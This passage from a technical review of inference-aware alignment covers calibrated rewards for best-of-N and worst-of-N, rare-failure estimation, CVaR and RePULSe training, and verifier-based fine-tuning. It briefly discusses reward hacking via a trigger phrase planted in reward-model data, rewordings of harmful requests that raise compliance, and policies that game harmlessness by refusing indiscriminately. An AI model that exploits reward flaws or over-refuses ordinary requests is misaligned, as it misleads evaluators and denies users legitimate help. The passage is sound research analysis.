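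Balashankar and colleagues solve the pair by iteration and call the result a fixed-point transformation. The first step starts from the reference, where $F(u)=u$, and gives a reward proportional to $u^{2N-1}$, or $u^7$ for best-of-4. Later steps replace $u$ with the updated $F$. They doubt whether alternation finds the optimum, but that doubt can be partly resolved here. $F$ is linear in the policy and $F^N$ is a convex function of $F$, so the best-of-N win rate is concave in the policy, and if the iteration settles, it has found the unique optimum.

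The fixed point gives the best trade-off of all the transformations the paper plots, but it depends on $\beta$ as well as $N$ and must be recomputed whenever either changes. The paper therefore also tests the family $e^{tu}$, which has a single parameter $t$. For worst-of-N, the transformation is $-e^{tu}$ with negative $t$. On the toy model, $e^{5u}$ is almost as good as the fixed point for best-of-2, and $e^{10u}$ is almost as good for best-of-4.

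The advantage shrinks as the policy moves further from the reference, so the choice of transformation matters most to a developer who wants to keep the model close to its starting point. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) prove in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* that any two smooth, strictly increasing transformations with a finite value and a nonzero slope at $u=1$ lead to the same policy as $\beta$ goes to zero, provided the developer scales $\beta$ to match the two slopes. With little regularisation, nearly all the probability is close to $u=1$, where such transformations are approximately linear. At about 3.1 nats, the large-$N$ win rate is 98.7% for $e^{10u}$ and 98.3% for the logarithm.

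### Calibrate, transform, train

The practical algorithm is InfAlign-CTRL (calibrate-and-transform reinforcement learning). For every training prompt, it draws $K=100$ responses from the reference policy, scores them with the reward model and stores the scores. During training, it scores each new response and estimates $u$ as the share of the 100 stored scores below the new one, with ties counting half. It then passes $e^{tu}$, in place of the raw reward, to Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF.

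Calibration uses only the order of the scores, so it makes them comparable across prompts. Balashankar and colleagues scored 100 responses to each of ten randomly chosen prompts and plotted score against rank. Most of the curves were far from straight, and they differed from prompt to prompt. A one-point gain in raw score can therefore mean a large jump in rank on one prompt and a tiny one on another, but training on raw scores would treat both gains as equal.

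With $K = 100$ samples, the estimate of $u$ is within about 0.14 of the true value for all responses to a prompt at once, with 95% confidence. An error of that size would multiply the reward $e^{10u}$ by four. Typical errors near the top of the ranking are much smaller. The standard error of the estimated rank is $\sqrt{u(1-u)/K}$, a formula Matrenok and colleagues use in their noise analysis. At the 95th percentile it is 0.02, which changes $e^{10u}$ by about a quarter.

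Resolution is a harder limit, since scores calibrated with 100 samples cannot rank responses within the top 1%. The transformation puts heavy weight on differences among the highest-scoring responses, which are the ones these scores cannot separate. In the toy model at 0.64 nats, a policy trained on $e^{10u}$ delivers a response from that top 1% in about 41% of best-of-4 selections.

Balashankar and colleagues estimate that calibration takes about 29% of total training time. They assume that a backward pass through the network takes twice as much computation as a forward pass. Calibration uses 100 forward passes per prompt, while training makes 80 passes over the data, each equivalent to three forward passes per prompt. With only ten passes over the data, calibration's share would rise to 77%. The stored scores do not depend on $t$ or $\beta$, however, so a developer who trains several versions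 needs to compute them only once.

### The PaLM-2 experiments

Balashankar and colleagues tested the method on three tasks. Two used Anthropic's dialogue data, in which annotators compared responses for helpfulness or harmlessness, and the third was summarising Reddit posts. The policy and the reward model both started from PaLM-2 S, a small version of a language model that Google released in 2023. A reward model built on the larger PaLM-2 M judged the responses. They compared the method with PPO on the raw reward, the distillation methods BOND and BoNBoN, and IPO, a DPO-like method that optimises the ordinary win rate. For each method, they trained policies at several values of $\beta$ and compared the resulting curves of win rate against KL divergence.

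InfAlign-CTRL had a best-of-4 win rate up to 3% higher than the best competitor on helpfulness and up to 8% higher on summaries. The harmlessness task used worst-of-N. The "3-8%" improvement in Balashankar and colleagues' abstract is the range of these maxima across tasks, so the typical gain along a curve is smaller.

The competitors lack both the explicit calibration and the transformation, so these comparisons don't separate the effects of the two. The single-response results help to do so, because calibration alone beat the competitors on helpfulness but only matched them on summaries. Calibration may therefore explain part of the 3% gain on helpfulness, while the larger gain on summaries probably comes from the transformation, the change that takes the sampling procedure into account.

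The toy model's predictions about $t$ were also correct on helpfulness, where $e^{5u}$ gave the better win rate for best-of-2 and $e^{10u}$ for best-of-4. This is good evidence for the theory, since a real model violates several of its assumptions. Both transformations also beat the methods without calibration at $N=2$, 4 and 32, so they helped even when $t$ was chosen for a different number of samples. Gains on both best-of-N tasks were larger at $N=32$ than at $N=4$. A larger $t$ might increase the gains at $N=32$ further, because in the toy model at 0.64 nats $e^{20u}$ wins about 96% of best-of-32 comparisons and $e^{10u}$ about 93%.

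Balashankar and colleagues also compared InfAlign-CTRL with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of responses to each prompt during training and scores each one relative to the group. This scoring is a kind of calibration, but it doesn't take the inference procedure into account. They used groups of 100 and two passes over the data for GRPO so that both methods had the same number of reward evaluations. The two methods performed about equally with one response, and InfAlign-CTRL did better with the best of four, as one would expect if the transformation were responsible. However, they ran only one iteration of GRPO's outer loop, with the policy that generates the groups held fixed, whereas GRPO normally updates that policy during training. A more direct test would give GRPO the same transformed reward.

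In an appendix, Balashankar and colleagues tested whether calibration reduces reward hacking. They added a fixed phrase to the start of the preferred responses in the reward model's training data, "Sure" for helpfulness and a stock refusal for harmlessness. They measured accuracy on test pairs with the phrase attached to the worse response. The calibrated reward models kept higher accuracy than the uncalibrated ones, which they take as a sign that the calibrated models relied less on the phrase.

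This result is hard to reconcile with the theory. Calibration provably never reverses the order of two responses to the same prompt, so calibrating a reward model's scores after training can at most turn a wrongly ordered pair into a tie. The calibrated models in this test presumably differ in some further way, perhaps because their training also used calibrated scores. The test measures only a reward model's accuracy on doctored pairs, not how a policy behaves after long optimisation against a flawed reward.

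### Where the theory stops applying

The universal trade-off, like the exact formulas for best-of-N, holds only when every response has a distinct reward and a tiny probability, so it fails on tasks where answers are either right or wrong. Suppose the reward is 1 or 0 and the reference model answers correctly with probability $p$. With ties counting half, a wrong answer has $u=(1-p)/2$ and a correct one has $u=1-p/2$. Both values depend on $p$, so the trade-off curve varies across models and prompts.

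On such a task the transformation sets only the gap in reward between right and wrong answers, so it can no longer reshape the distribution within a prompt. It does change the weight of one prompt relative to another. Under the identity transformation the gap is always 0.5. Under $e^{10u}$, it is about 55 times as large for a prompt that the reference solves 10% of the time as for one it solves 90% of the time. Giving hard problems more weight may well suit a system with several attempts, but the integrals for continuous rewards do not determine how much more. Graded rewards, such as the share of a program's tests that pass, fit the theory better. *The Best of N Worlds*, which trains code models for best-of-N by a different method, also reports that continuous rewards were crucial to its success.

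The judge, PaLM-2 M, agreed with human preferences on 76 to 78% of the test pairs, about as often as human annotators agree with each other on these tasks. Random mistakes would make a true difference between two policies look smaller. But the judge and the reward model belong to the same family and learned from the same preference datasets, so they may well share mistakes, and a policy that exploits a shared mistake would appear to improve. Best-of-N makes this worse. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) explains that errors at the tail of the response distribution can lead selection to return responses with a high modelled reward and poor actual quality. InfAlign's transformation moves probability into that tail before selection, and the theory doesn't account for this risk because it treats the reward used to select responses as the standard of quality.

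The evidence also comes only from PaLM-2 S, a small model from a generation that Google replaced long ago. The toy calculation does not depend on model size, so the effect should have the same direction in larger models. Experiments on other models are needed to measure how much of the predicted gain remains when optimisation is imperfect.

Many procedures are outside the calibrated class. Majority voting depends on which responses share a final answer, and tree search depends on partial responses. The lemma applies to any procedure that maps one distribution to another, and the coupled equations apply if the derivative also exists, but majority voting and tree search have no one-dimensional toy model on which to find $\Phi$.

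Balashankar and colleagues also tested a procedure just outside the definition, called rewind-and-repeat. It samples until a response scores above the reference's 85th percentile, with a maximum of 32 attempts. The threshold is based on the reference's ranks instead of the policy's own, but everything still depends on $u$, so the toy model applies. At 0.64 nats, it predicts an average of about 2.1 attempts for the logarithm, 1.9 for the identity and 1.8 for $e^{10u}$, compared with 6.6 for the reference. In the experiments on helpfulness, policies trained with exponential rewards again did better than the competitors. The toy figures suggest that much of the reduction in attempts comes from alignment of any kind.

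### What later work has taken up

Matrenok and colleagues use the same calibrated reward, under the name "quantile reward", and replace reinforcement learning with a regression on stored data. The RLHF solution satisfies $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=r-\beta\log Z$, so one could fit a policy to it directly if $Z$ were known. For raw rewards $Z$ is out of reach. If the scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and $\beta=0.1$, a usable estimate needs around $e^{100}$ samples per prompt. For the calibrated reward, $u$ is uniform and the integral is exact:

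$$Z=\int_0^1e^{u/\beta}\,du=\beta\,(e^{1/\beta}-1).$$

This method also works for any other transformation $\Phi$ with a finite integral $\int_0^1e^{\Phi(u)/\beta}du$, so a developer could use it with InfAlign's exponential or fixed-point rewards. The main experiments use $u$ without a transformation, and the logarithm did slightly worse in preliminary tests.

Their results support the calibration step on newer models and with more thorough tuning, which involved training 225 models for each algorithm. Starting from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and the public preference dataset UltraFeedback, the calibrated method reached a length-adjusted win rate of 49.8% on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark where a language model judges responses. DPO reached 39.4% and SimPO, a DPO variant, reached 47.0%. With Mistral 7B, the three methods tied at 38.8%. On LeetCode programming problems, the calibrated method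 passed 32.7% of tests on average and DPO passed 30.2%. All of these scores are for single responses, so they don't test InfAlign's claim about several samples.

Matrenok and colleagues calibrated rewards with one to 20 reference responses per prompt in all their experiments. A few were enough when the training data came from a stronger model, whose responses mostly outrank the reference policy's. When the training responses came from the reference policy itself, more samples kept improving the result. InfAlign-CTRL is closer to the second case because its PPO training starts at the reference policy. Its exponential rewards also depend on accurate ranks for the top responses, so three samples may not be enough to replace the 100 it uses.

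Other work does not use the calibrated reward. Most of the recent methods for inference-time objectives that Mahajan and colleagues list train on batches of responses and estimate from each batch how much a response contributed to the outcome. They thereby estimate the derivative in the coupled equations from samples, without having to sum over all responses, store reference scores or assume that rewards are continuous. Mahajan and colleagues' own method draws each response in a batch from a different policy, so it falls outside InfAlign's framework, where the procedure acts on one policy at a time.

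## Training against the worst of many samples

Best-of-N works because the system discards every response except the highest-scoring one. When a chatbot with millions of users sends every response it generates, some users receive the rare bad ones. If each response is harmful with probability $q$, the chance of at least one harmful response among $n$ independent ones is $1-(1-q)^n$. When $q$ is 1 in 10,000, a test of 100 responses has about a 1% chance of including a harmful one, while 10,000 responses have about a 63% chance.

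An average failure rate also hides how failures are spread over prompts, just as pass@1 did for policies A and B. A model that always fails on 1% of prompts and never on the rest has the same average as one that fails 1% of the time on every prompt. If each prompt is sampled 100 times, the first model still fails on 1% of prompts, but the second fails at least once on 63% of them.

### Estimating rare failures

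In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on 313 harmful requests, using five open models trained to refuse them. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each complied with 1.6% of the requests when they gave only their most probable response. After 10,000 random samples per request, Llama had complied at least once with 74.0% and Qwen with 63.9%. The safest of the five, Olmo-3-7B, went from 0.3% to 17.9%.

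Some of these failures may be mistakes by the judge, a language model that scored each response. A judge that wrongly flagged one safe response in 10,000 would mark 63% of requests as failures even if every response were safe. Olmo's figure is much lower, so false alarms are probably not the main explanation, at least if the judge errs about equally often on each model.

Sampling every prompt thousands of times takes a lot of compute, so *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) extrapolates from a small test. The method estimates each test prompt's failure probability $p$, which can be above zero even if every sampled response was safe, and converts it to a score $-\log(-\log p)$. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that near the top of the range, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls linearly as the score rises.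 Fitting a line to the ten riskiest prompts in a test of 1,000 and extending it predicts how risky the worst prompt in 100,000 will be. The chance of at least one failure in deployment is $1-\prod_i(1-p_i)$, with one factor for each prompt that users send.

Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on Claude models, with prompts asking about dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler log-normal fit. Most of the experiments measured the probability of a specified harmful text, which takes less compute than sampling and judging responses. The forecasts assume that test prompts and deployment prompts come from the same distribution.

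Angell and colleagues reduce the number of samples each estimate needs. They alter a copy of the model so that it produces harmful responses more often, sample from the copy, and weight each harmful response by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the copy. The average weight is an unbiased estimate of the original failure probability. The method matched brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

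*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found prompts on which models alternate between refusing and complying under identical settings. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) found failures in many more risk categories than a test with few samples per prompt had shown. In both papers, taking more samples per prompt changed how models compared with each other. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) fits a statistical model to a few attempts per request and predicts the failure rate for a larger number of attempts.

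### The worst-of-N objective

To improve the tail rather than only measure it, Balashankar and colleagues use the InfAlign framework to train for worst-of-N, the lowest-scoring of $N$ responses. This represents a user who keeps trying until the model fails.

The lowest of $N$ reference responses has a calibrated reward above $u$ only if all $N$ do, which happens with probability $(1-u)^N$. The lowest reward therefore has density $N(1-u)^{N-1}$ and average $1/(N+1)$, so the worst of four responses is, on average, at the 20th percentile.

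With $F(u)$ again the share of the trained policy's responses that have a calibrated reward of at most $u$, its worst response beats the reference's worst with probability

$$W^{\mathrm{WoN}}=N\int_0^1\big(1-F(u)\big)^N(1-u)^{N-1}\,du.$$

The optimal reward for this objective has slope $N^2(1-F(u))^{N-1}(1-u)^{N-1}$, which is the best-of-N slope with the ranks reversed. At the start of training, when $F(u)=u$, the slope for worst-of-4 is 16 at the bottom of the range, 0.25 at the median and zero at the top.

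The simpler exponential reward, $-e^{-|t|u}$, has a similar shape. With $t=-10$, moving a response up slightly from the very bottom raises the reward about 150 times as much as the same move at the median. The best-of-N reward, $e^{10u}$, is steepest near the top. The next table gives the win rates that Balashankar and colleagues' formulas imply for an ideal policy at a KL divergence of 0.64 nats, when both policies use the procedure named in the column.

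| Reward | One response | Best of 4 | Worst of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\log u$ | 80% | 80% | 95% |
| $u$ | 80% | 83% | 92% |
| $e^{10u}$ | 74% | 90% | 70% |
| $-e^{-10u}$ | 77% | 72% | 97% |

The policy trained for best-of-4 scores lowest in the table when the worst response counts, and the policy trained for the worst response scores lowest when the best one counts. Training with the reward $-e^{-10u}$ removes almost all of the bottom tenth of responses, but makes the very best ones only 2.4 times as likely. The logarithm is close to optimal here because it also penalises low ranks heavily. A developer who already distils best-of-N would therefore gain only about two points from the specialised reward.

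### The harmlessness experiment

On the harmlessness dialogues, Balashankar and colleagues report worst-of-4 win rates up to 5% higher than those of the best competing method. They link this gain to calibration but also say that the negative exponential rewards did best, so it is unclear how much each contributed. The best value of $t$ was $-10$, as the toy model had predicted.

These win rates are relative. A policy wins when its worst response ranks above the reference's worst, even if both are harmful. It can also win when both are harmless and the judge prefers the policy's response for some other reason. The figure doesn't show how often the model produces a response that a developer would call a failure.

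Four samples are also too few to reveal much about rare failures. A failure with probability 1 in 10,000 appears in about 0.04% of batches of four, so training could double its probability or eliminate it without visibly changing the win rate. The worst of $N$ responses falls, on average, at the lowest 1-in-10,000 quantile only when $N$ is about 10,000. Calibration cannot rank responses within the lowest 1%, just as it cannot within the top 1%.

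### Conditional value-at-risk

A second group of methods uses the size of the reward as well as its rank. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, is the average outcome among the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases. With $\alpha=0.1$, training maximises the average reward of the worst tenth of responses, and with $\alpha=1$ it reduces to ordinary RLHF.

CVaR weights all responses in the worst fraction $\alpha$ equally and ignores the rest, while worst-of-N gives smoothly decreasing weight from the worst response to the best. The average quantile of the weighted responses is the same for both when $\alpha=2/(N+1)$, so worst-of-4 corresponds roughly to $\alpha=0.4$. Both raise the weight of a rare failure by a limited factor, $1/\alpha$ for CVaR and about $N$ for worst-of-N.

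*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) implements this by generating a batch of responses and updating the policy only on those with the lowest returns. Training starts with the full batch, so that the model also learns from good responses, and the selection gradually shrinks. They trained GPT-2 to continue film reviews positively and online comments without toxicity. On the most negative review openings, average sentiment was −0.44, compared with −1.16 for ordinary RLHF. This difference is uncertain because the standard deviations over three training runs were 0.51 and 0.37. The gains on two toxicity tasks were smaller, but several times as large as the variation between runs. The model also became slightly worse at predicting ordinary positive reviews.

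Each batch contained one response per prompt, so the "tail" here consists mostly of difficult prompts. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, instead define CVaR over the possible responses to each prompt, which is closer to worst-of-N. They use the identity

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)=\max_\eta\Big\{\eta-\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\eta-Z,0)\big]\Big\},$$

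where $Z$ is the reward after subtracting the KL penalty. The best $\eta$ is the threshold that separates the worst fraction $\alpha$ from the rest. A small network learns to predict it for each prompt, so training does not have to sort responses and discard most of them.

Their policy takes $\alpha$ as an input, which lets a developer choose the degree of caution after training. The main experiments used Pythia-70M, a very small model, and compared this adjustable policy with separate policies, each trained for one value of $\alpha$. On film reviews, the policy trained for $\alpha=0.1$ scored 0.66 on the worst 20% of responses, and the policy trained for $\alpha=0.9$ scored 0.29. On the worst 80%, the first scored 0.79 and the second 0.89. The standard deviations are around 0.25, but the theory predicts this trade-off. The adjustable policy scored 0.67 on the worst 20% and 0.90 on the worst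 80%, about as well as the better of the two separate policies in each case.

The trade-off disappeared on safety data. The most cautious policy scored higher than the least cautious one on both the worst 20% of responses (8.48 against 5.57) and the worst 80% (9.14 against 8.74). But the scores came from a model that measures only harm, so they would not reflect any loss of helpfulness.

### Failures that training never samples

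In theory, a policy trained on $-e^{-10u}$ almost never gives a response from the bottom tenth of the reference's range. In practice, reinforcement learning directly lowers the probability of a bad response only when the policy produces it. If a failure has a probability of 1 in 10,000, one pass over 20,000 prompts, with one response each, yields only about two examples of it. CVaR methods that select from the policy's own samples have the same difficulty.

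*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains a second model to produce low-reward responses. The second model's target distribution is the current policy reweighted towards those responses, $\pi^-(y\mid x)\propto\pi(y\mid x)\,e^{-c\,r(x,y)}$ with $c>0$. The method, RePULSe, combines ordinary reinforcement learning on the policy's samples with updates that lower the policy's probability of producing responses drawn approximately from $\pi^-$.

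The first test of RePULSe used a single prompt with two-token responses, so the total probability of a list of offensive words could be calculated exactly. With ordinary reinforcement learning, this probability fell quickly and then almost stopped falling. With RePULSe, it continued to fall to a much lower level, and the average reward was nearly the same.

Larger tests used models with 135 million and one billion parameters and a mixture of adversarial and ordinary prompts. A response counted as bad if the reward model scored it below a fixed threshold, so the tests measured an absolute failure rate instead of a win rate. RePULSe achieved a better trade-off between average return and failure rate than the other methods did, particularly when failures were rare, even though it made half as many policy updates to keep the number of samples equal. The models were small and had little left to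 gain from training, and Zhao and colleagues expect the method to do less well when training stops early. RePULSe also trains a model to behave badly, and that model could do harm if it leaked.

### Attackers who change the prompt, and models that refuse

Worst-of-N assumes $N$ independent responses to one prompt. Attackers do exploit repeated sampling, but they can also change the prompt between samples. *CARM* (2026) uses the worst of $k$ samples to measure how consistently a model solves mathematics problems, and warns against treating this as a measure of robustness to adversarial changes in the input.

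The wording of a request can matter more than the number of attempts. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to defeat the safety training, and the probability of failure often shifted by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Microsoft's Phi-4, the estimated probability rose from about 1 in a million with the original wording to 19% with the worst of the 25 rewordings. Even 10,000 attempts with the original wording would have only about a 1% chance of succeeding at least once.

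Adding rewordings to the training prompts would help, but worst-of-N training would still average over them, so one weak wording among many safe ones would get little weight. Chaudhary and colleagues select the worst prompts in a batch, which fits this threat better. Neither objective accounts for an attacker who adapts to the model's replies, and Jones and colleagues likewise restrict their misuse forecasts to attackers who don't adapt.

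A policy can also improve its worst response by refusing more often. A policy that always gives the same polite refusal has no bad tail, and a judge of harmlessness is unlikely to give it a low score. The KL penalty gives limited protection against this. If the reference already refuses a prompt 53% of the time, a policy that always refuses, with the same mix of wordings, has a divergence of only 0.64 nats, the same as the policies in the table above. Refusal is the desired result for harmful requests, but it may spread to harmless requests that resemble them.

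A harmlessness win rate cannot distinguish a safer model from one that refuses indiscriminately. Telling them apart requires both a failure rate on harmful prompts and a measure of usefulness on ordinary ones. Zhao and colleagues' comparison partly meets this requirement, because a policy that refused everything should lose reward on the ordinary prompts in their mixture.

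## Fine-tuning a model for selection by a verifier

InfAlign's theory treats the score that selects a response as the measure of its quality. This is a poor fit for a system that selects answers to mathematics questions with a learned verifier $r(x,y)$, because the user wants a high true reward $R(x,y)$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Chow and colleagues therefore train for the true reward of whichever answer the verifier selects:

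$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{bon}}(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R(x,y)\big],\qquad y=\arg\max_{y_i\in\{y_1,\dots,y_N\}} r(x,y_i),\quad y_i\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x).$$

A small disagreement between $r$ and $R$ can have a large effect. Suppose a model gives a certain wrong answer 5% of the time, and the verifier scores that answer above everything else the model produces. With single responses, this mistake lowers accuracy by five percentage points. Best-of-32 returns the wrong answer whenever it appears among the 32 samples, which happens 81% of the time.

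### A gradient through the selection step

Training by gradient requires knowing how a small change in the model's parameters $\theta$ changes the result. The argmax doesn't provide this, because a small change in the scores usually leaves the same response in first place and occasionally switches the winner abruptly. Smooth substitutes for the argmax exist, but Chow and colleagues reject them because they introduce errors and take much more computation. They work with the distribution of delivered answers instead, using the exponential approximation that Gui and colleagues derived for best-of-N:

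$$\pi_{\mathrm{bon}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(\lambda_N\,Q_\pi(x,y)\big).$$

Here $Q_\pi(x,y)$ is the calibrated reward of $y$, measured against the model in training instead of a fixed reference, so it changes as the model learns. The constant $\lambda_N$ gives the tilted policy the same KL divergence from $\pi$ as the standard formula gives for best-of-N:

$$\frac{(\lambda_N-1)e^{\lambda_N}+1}{e^{\lambda_N}-1}-\log\frac{e^{\lambda_N}-1}{\lambda_N}=\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}.$$

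The solution is about 4.9 for $N=4$, 9.1 for $N=8$ and 33 for $N=32$, so $N+1$ is a good rule of thumb.

The approximation assumes that no two responses have the same score, so it can be far off when an exact check scores every response 0 or 1. If a model solves a problem 10% of the time, best-of-32 with such a check succeeds 97% of the time, but the exponential form gives 75%.

### Learning from expert answers

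The first algorithm, BoN-SFT, is a form of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning maximises the average of $\log\pi(y\mid x)$ over expert answers $y$. BoN-SFT maximises the average of $\log\pi_{\mathrm{bon}}(y\mid x)$, so that the selected answer, not each sample, resembles the expert's. With the exponential form, this becomes

$$\log\pi(y\mid x)+\lambda_N Q_\pi(x,y)-\log Z_\pi(x),$$

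where $Z_\pi(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The gradient is the average of the following expression over expert answers, minus its average over the answers that best-of-N currently delivers:

$$\nabla_\theta f(x,y)=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\lambda_N\,\mathbb E_{y'\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)\,\mathbf 1\{r(x,y)<r(x,y')\}\big].$$

A step in the direction $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ makes the response $y$ more likely. For an expert answer, the first part therefore imitates the expert, as ordinary fine-tuning does. The second part makes the model less likely to produce any response $y'$ that the verifier prefers to the expert's answer, because such a response would win the selection. Subtracting the same expression for the delivered answers stops the training once they have the same distribution as the expert's. (In the revised preprint,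 Chow and colleagues replace the yes-or-no comparison of scores with a smooth function of their difference.)

BoN-SFT requires less of each sample than ordinary imitation does. A model whose single responses match the experts' exceeds the median expert score half the time. With 32 responses, each one needs to exceed that score only about 2% of the time for the best of them to exceed it half the time. The model can spread the rest of its probability over other attempts.

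### Learning from reward

BoN-RL uses the true reward in place of expert answers. Its gradient is

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{bon}}}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,(R-b)\big]-\lambda_N\,\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{bon}},\,y'\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)\,\mathbf 1\{r(x,y)<r(x,y')\}\,(R-b)\big],$$

where $R$ is the true reward of the delivered answer $y$ and $b$ is the average reward of delivered answers to the same prompt. Subtracting $b$ reduces noise without changing the expected gradient.

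The first term is ordinary reinforcement learning applied to the delivered answer. The second adjusts the probability of responses the verifier would have ranked above it. If the delivered answer is correct, training makes those responses less likely. If it is wrong, training makes them more likely, and later updates reverse this for any that turn out to be wrong too.

Both terms reduce the probability of the misleading answer in the earlier example. The first does so when the system delivers that answer, and the second when the system delivers a correct answer that the misleading one would have outscored. Ordinary reinforcement learning would encourage the misleading answer if it used the verifier's score. If it used the true reward, it would discourage the answer, but only as a mistake that the model makes 5% of the time.

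BoN-RL needs many samples because the model must generate $N$ responses for each answer it delivers. Chow and colleagues suggest reducing the number of samples by using the BOND method of Sessa and colleagues to train a second policy that imitates best-of-N, and sampling from that policy instead.

### Weights for right-or-wrong rewards

The gradient is simpler when the verifier is an exact check, so that $r=R$ and both are 0 or 1. If one response to the prompt is wrong with probability $p$, best-of-N succeeds with probability $1-p^N$, and

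$$\nabla_\theta(1-p^N)=N p^{N-1}\,\nabla_\theta(1-p)=Np^{N-1}\,\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\mathbf 1\{R=1\}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

The expectation is over the model's own samples. Best-of-N delivers each correct response $(1-p^N)/(1-p)$ times as often as the model generates it, so an average over delivered answers must divide by this factor. The weight on a correct delivered answer is then

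$$\bar g_N^+(p)=\frac{Np^{N-1}(1-p)}{1-p^N}.$$

This gives the positive-only method, BoN-RLB(P), which ignores wrong answers, so it works when a system has recorded only its successes. For $N=1$ the weight is 1 on every prompt, as in ordinary reinforcement learning without a baseline. For larger $N$ the weight is between 0 and 1, and it approaches 1 only on prompts that the model almost always fails.

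The full method, BoN-RLB, also learns from the wrong answers that the system delivers when every sample fails. Its weights on correct and wrong answers are

$$g_N^+(p)=\frac{Np^{N-1}}{1-p^N},\qquad g^-(p)=\frac{Np}{1-p}.$$

The table shows their values for $N=8$.

| Failure probability $p$ | Best-of-8 succeeds | Weight on correct answers | Weight on wrong answers | Positive-only weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
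| 0.3 | 99.99% | 0.002 | 3.4 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 8 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 57% | 6.7 | 72 | 0.67 |
| 0.99 | 8% | 97 | 792 | 0.97 |

A correct answer to a prompt the model solves 10% of the time has nearly 4,000 times as much weight as a correct answer to a prompt it solves 70% of the time.

Chow and colleagues add the wrong-answer term in their lemma and its proof in the appendix, but subtract it in their pseudocode. Adding the term makes wrong answers more likely, but it is algebraically correct because the weight $g_N^+$ is $1/(1-p)$ times the positive-only weight, and the added term cancels exactly this excess. Subtracting the term agrees with their description of moving probability away from incorrect responses.

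Subtracting still makes correct answers more likely on average, but the expected step is $(1+p)/(1-p)$ times the true gradient. This factor is 1.9 at $p=0.3$ and 19 at $p=0.9$, so the pseudocode gives hard prompts considerably more emphasis than pass@N would. If the experiments followed the pseudocode, as seems likely, the BoN-RLB results come from this more aggressive variant.

Large weights also make training noisy, because one lucky success on a hard problem can dominate an update. Chow and colleagues limit this by keeping the estimate of $p$ between 0.01 and 0.99, and they recommend the positive-only weights as a more stable alternative.

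### Temperature and the number of samples

Before any training, Chow and colleagues measured how the value of extra samples depends on the sampling temperature. They used Gemma 2 models with two and nine billion parameters, which Google released in 2024, on the MATH benchmark. With an exact check, accuracy at temperature $T$ closely follows

$$\mathrm{pass@}N\approx\exp\!\big(a(T)\,N^{b(T)}\big).$$

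Both $a$ and $b$ must be negative for accuracy to rise towards 1 as $N$ grows. The best temperature also rises with $N$. A system with few attempts should stay close to the model's most probable solutions, whereas one with many attempts can try more varied ones, because the verifier discards the failures.

A learned verifier changes this result. Lower temperatures generally gave better best-of-N accuracy. Accuracy tended to fall as $N$ grew, faster at high temperatures, and kept improving only at very low ones. Chow and colleagues attribute the fall to verifier errors, since a larger and more random batch is more likely to contain a bad solution that the verifier ranks first. The decline was milder when the policy and the verifier each had nine billion parameters.

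Sampling more than one response can still improve the score. In the fine-tuning experiments, the two-billion-parameter model scored about 22% with a single response and 26.8% with best-of-32 at temperature 1.0. But its pass@32 was 60.0%, so the verifier chose a correct solution in fewer than half of the batches that contained one.

### What training achieved on Gemma 2B

For the main experiments, Chow and colleagues trained on 12,000 MATH problems and tested on 500 others. The verifier was a separate Gemma 2B model, trained on solutions by Gemini 1.5 Flash, a larger Google model, to predict whether a solution was correct. Its training solutions therefore came from a different model than the one it judged, which may have contributed to its errors. For programming, they trained on MBPP and tested on HumanEval, both sets of short Python tasks.

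BoN-RLB and BoN-RLB(P) were compared with two versions of BoN-RL. During training, BoN-RL-V selects answers with the learned verifier, and BoN-RL-S selects them with the true reward.

| Measure | Before training | After inference-aware training | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, best-of-32 with the learned verifier | 26.8% | 30.8% | BoN-RL-V |
| MATH, single response | 22% | 26% | BoN-RL-V |
| MATH, pass@32 | 60.0% | 67.0% | BoN-RL-S |
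| HumanEval, pass@16 | 61.6% | 67.1% | BoN-RLB(P) |

Ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward slightly lowered pass@32 on MATH and reduced pass@16 on HumanEval to 59.8%. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so that drop is about three problems and could easily be chance. The rise to 67.1% is about nine problems. The seven-point gain in pass@32 on MATH is the stronger result because it amounts to 35 of the 500 test problems.

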